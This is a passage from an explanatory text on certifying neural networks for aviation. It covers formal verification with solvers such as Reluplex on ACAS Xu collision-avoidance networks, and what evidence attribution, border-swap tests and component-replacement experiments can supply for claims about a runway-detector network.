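Learning assurance and the Collins evidence both rely on samples, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* points out that no finite set of tests covers every input. Formal verification, which Cheng and colleagues used on their motorway networks, covers a whole range of inputs by calculation. Engineers write the property as a formula, and a program called a solver searches for an input that violates it. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds for the entire range.

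The two-neuron network that calculates a distance is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1 if both inputs are between 0 and 1. Each rectifier either passes on its sum or outputs 0, which gives four cases:

| h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) | h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) | Output | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on its sum | 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| 0 | Passes on its sum | x₂ − x₁ | 1 |
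| Passes on its sum | Passes on its sum | 0, because x₁ = x₂ | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, because x₁ = x₂ | 0 |

The output is at most 1 in every case, so the property holds for infinitely many inputs. The proof uses both neurons but doesn't attribute the property to either one. The same method also finds the error that a test with complete coverage missed. If h₂ is max(0, 3x₂ − 3x₁), the output in the second row can reach 3, and the solver returns a counterexample such as (0, 1).

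In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, the first solver of its kind designed for deep networks. They applied it to early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One of the ten properties they tested requires that a network never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved that the networks it checked satisfy this property. It also found a counterexample to another property, which is as useful to an engineer as a proof.

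The proof supports the requirement directly, without anyone having to find out which neurons recognise an approaching aircraft. Engineers can run the same check on the next version after retraining, whereas they might have to establish a claim about particular neurons from scratch. But a solver checks only the properties that someone has written down, so the proofs do not rule out other, unintended behaviour, which classical traces are supposed to help reveal.

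Scale is the main obstacle. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 rectifiers, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of the kind in the table. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a rectifier into two cases only when it has to, but some of its checks still ran out of time. Newer solvers can handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether the answer stays the same when each pixel of one photograph changes by at most a small amount. A proof may also treat the weights as exact numbers, although the aircraft's computer rounds them. Another obstacle is that nobody has a formula for what counts as a runway or a pedestrian.

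### Four claims about a runway detector

Suppose a team has trained a detector that takes a camera image, outputs a score between 0 and 1, and reports a runway if the score is above 0.5. The team wants to make a claim about the detector that goes beyond its test results. This is a current question in aviation, where *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) connects the study of a network's internal parts with learning assurance for a system of this type. How much evidence the team needs depends on the exact claim.

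### "This output depended on these pixels"

To support this claim, the team has to change the pixels in this one image and run the detector again. It also has to say what it put in their place. Suppose the team uses a simulator to paint over the white markings at the start of the runway, the lines along its edges, or both:

| Start markings | Edge lines | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.92 |
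| Painted over | Visible | 0.90 |
| Visible | Painted over | 0.89 |
| Painted over | Painted over | 0.15 |

As with the maximum of two units, only changing both together reveals the dependence. Attribution can express this well. With the fully painted image as the baseline, the Shapley value of the start markings is the average of what they add without and with the edge lines:

½ · [(0.89 − 0.15) + (0.92 − 0.90)] = 0.38

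The edge lines get 0.39 by the same calculation, and the two values add up to the full difference of 0.77. Attribution can therefore supply the evidence for this claim, as long as the team uses a plausible image as the baseline and states which one it used.

A map from Integrated Gradients with a black baseline is weaker evidence. A nonzero attribution means the detector responds to that pixel somewhere on the path between black and the photograph, but possibly only in a darkened version that no camera would record. Black tyre marks on the runway would get almost no attribution, like the pedestrian's black coat.

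### "The detector does not rely on the image border"

This claim is negative and covers every image in the domain, so a single image can refute it but not establish it. The team first has to define the border, for example as the outer 10 pixels on each side of a 200-by-200 image, or 7,600 of its 40,000 pixels. It also has to decide what counts as relying on the border. Counting only changes in the decision is a looser standard than counting any change in the score.

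The team can then give each test image the border of another, randomly chosen image. If the decision stays the same in n independent tests, the team can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of changed decisions is below about 3/n, or 0.1 percent for 3,000 tests. The swap leaves a visible seam, which may itself change the decision, so any change needs checking. An unchanged decision is more convincing because it stayed the same despite the seam. The result covers only borders like those in the sample. An unusual border, such as one with a logo that no test image contained, might change the decision.

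Attribution can help refute the claim but can't support it. A pixel can have an attribution of 0 and still affect the output, so even a hundred maps with nothing highlighted at the edge wouldn't establish the claim. A bright patch at the edge of a single map is more informative, because the team can use it to decide which borders to test first.

The team can also avoid the question by adding a line of ordinary code that cuts off the outer 10 pixels before the image reaches the network, and retraining the network on the smaller images. The claim is then true for any weights, and an assessor can trace the line to its own requirement in the classical way. However, the detector loses any useful information at the edge. In a crosswind, pilots point the nose to one side of the runway, which moves the runway towards the edge of the image, so the team would have to check that the cropped image still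 shows it.

### "These components suffice on the tested inputs"

Suppose the team believes that 20 of the detector's 1,000 components are responsible for detecting runways. To test this, it needs pairs of images that differ only in whether there is a runway. These are hard to photograph, but a simulator can render the same approach twice, once with grass in place of the runway. The team runs the detector on the image with the runway, replaces the activations of the other 980 components with their activations from the image without it, and checks whether the detector still reports a runway.

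If it does so for 294 of 300 pairs, the team can be 95 percent confident that the 20 components suffice for at least about 96 percent of such images. This assumes the team chose the components using different images and fixed the success criterion in advance. The report should say how the team replaced the other activations and which connections it kept, since both choices can greatly change the result.

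Attribution can help with the search, because the gradient estimates that researchers use to find circuits can shortlist components with far less computation than testing each one. Only the replacement experiment shows that the shortlist suffices. The claim must also keep the words "on the tested inputs". If all 300 approaches were in clear weather, the 20 components might fail in fog where the complete detector would work.

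### "No other component affects the property"

An engineer would need this much stronger claim to link the requirement to those 20 components in the classical way, but the previous experiment doesn't support it. The experiment shows that the detector can detect a runway when the other 980 components behave as if there were none. One of those components might still suppress the score when it responds to something else, such as a shadow across the runway.

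Removing the other components one at a time takes 980 experiments per image, but misses components that can compensate for each other. Testing every pair would take another 479,710 experiments per image, and there are about 10²⁹⁵ possible sets. The results would also have to hold for every image in the domain. Attributions of 0 for all 980 components would not prove that they have no effect across the domain, because the attributions apply to the images and baseline the team used. A solver could in principle prove that the other components cannot push the score below 0.5, but the limits of scale already described would apply to a whole detector, and there is no formula for a runway.

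The practical alternative is again to change the product. The team can fix the activations of the 980 components at their averages. Each fixed activation multiplied by its weight is a constant, so the team can add these constants to the biases of the remaining components and delete the 980. The claim is then true because there are no other components. But the smaller network is a new version and has to pass every test again over the whole domain. If it misses runways in snow that the original detector found, the deleted components did affect the property.
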